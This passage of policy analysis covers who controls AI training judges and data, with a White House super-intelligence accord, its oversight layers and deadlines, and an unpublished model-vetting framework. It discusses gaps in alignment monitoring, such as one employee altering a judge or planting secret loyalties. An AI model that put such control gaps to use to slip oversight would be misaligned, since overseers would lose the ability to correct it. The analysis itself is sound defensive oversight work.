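OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about who writes their published principles than about who controls their judges. Pistillo and colleagues describe company disclosures about delegating research to AI as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve certain decisions, but has not said which. In the disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues discuss, the companies don't specify who may change a judge or add training data. Those disclosures are about delegation to agents, though, so companies may have published such rules elsewhere.

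The main US government commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in early reports). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

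The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the White House published on 3 December after a meeting with the companies.

| Step for each company | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
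| Bring minimum in-house standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

On paper, the accord separates duties, because the people who run the controls are not the only ones who check them. Its commitments are voluntary, though, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The board committee matters most as a check on an executive overriding the controls, provided that the executive can't choose or remove its members.

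The accord's specific concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could address all of these and still let one employee alter a judge. Monitoring a model's alignment during training could include checks on the judge, but neither the four layers nor the deadlines require such checks. They also don't entitle the auditor to see a judge's instructions and scores.

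The government's own vetting of models is even harder to assess. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for examining leading models before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only a select group of companies knew the details. On 9 September a coalition was still asking Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the government looks for secret loyalties or whether it examines anything besides the finished model.

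Companies could use the roadmaps due on 31 December to say which roles can change a constitution, a judge or a training set, and which roles must approve the change. They could leave out employees' names, because these would help foreign recruiters. Auditors could then compare the published rules with the signed logs.
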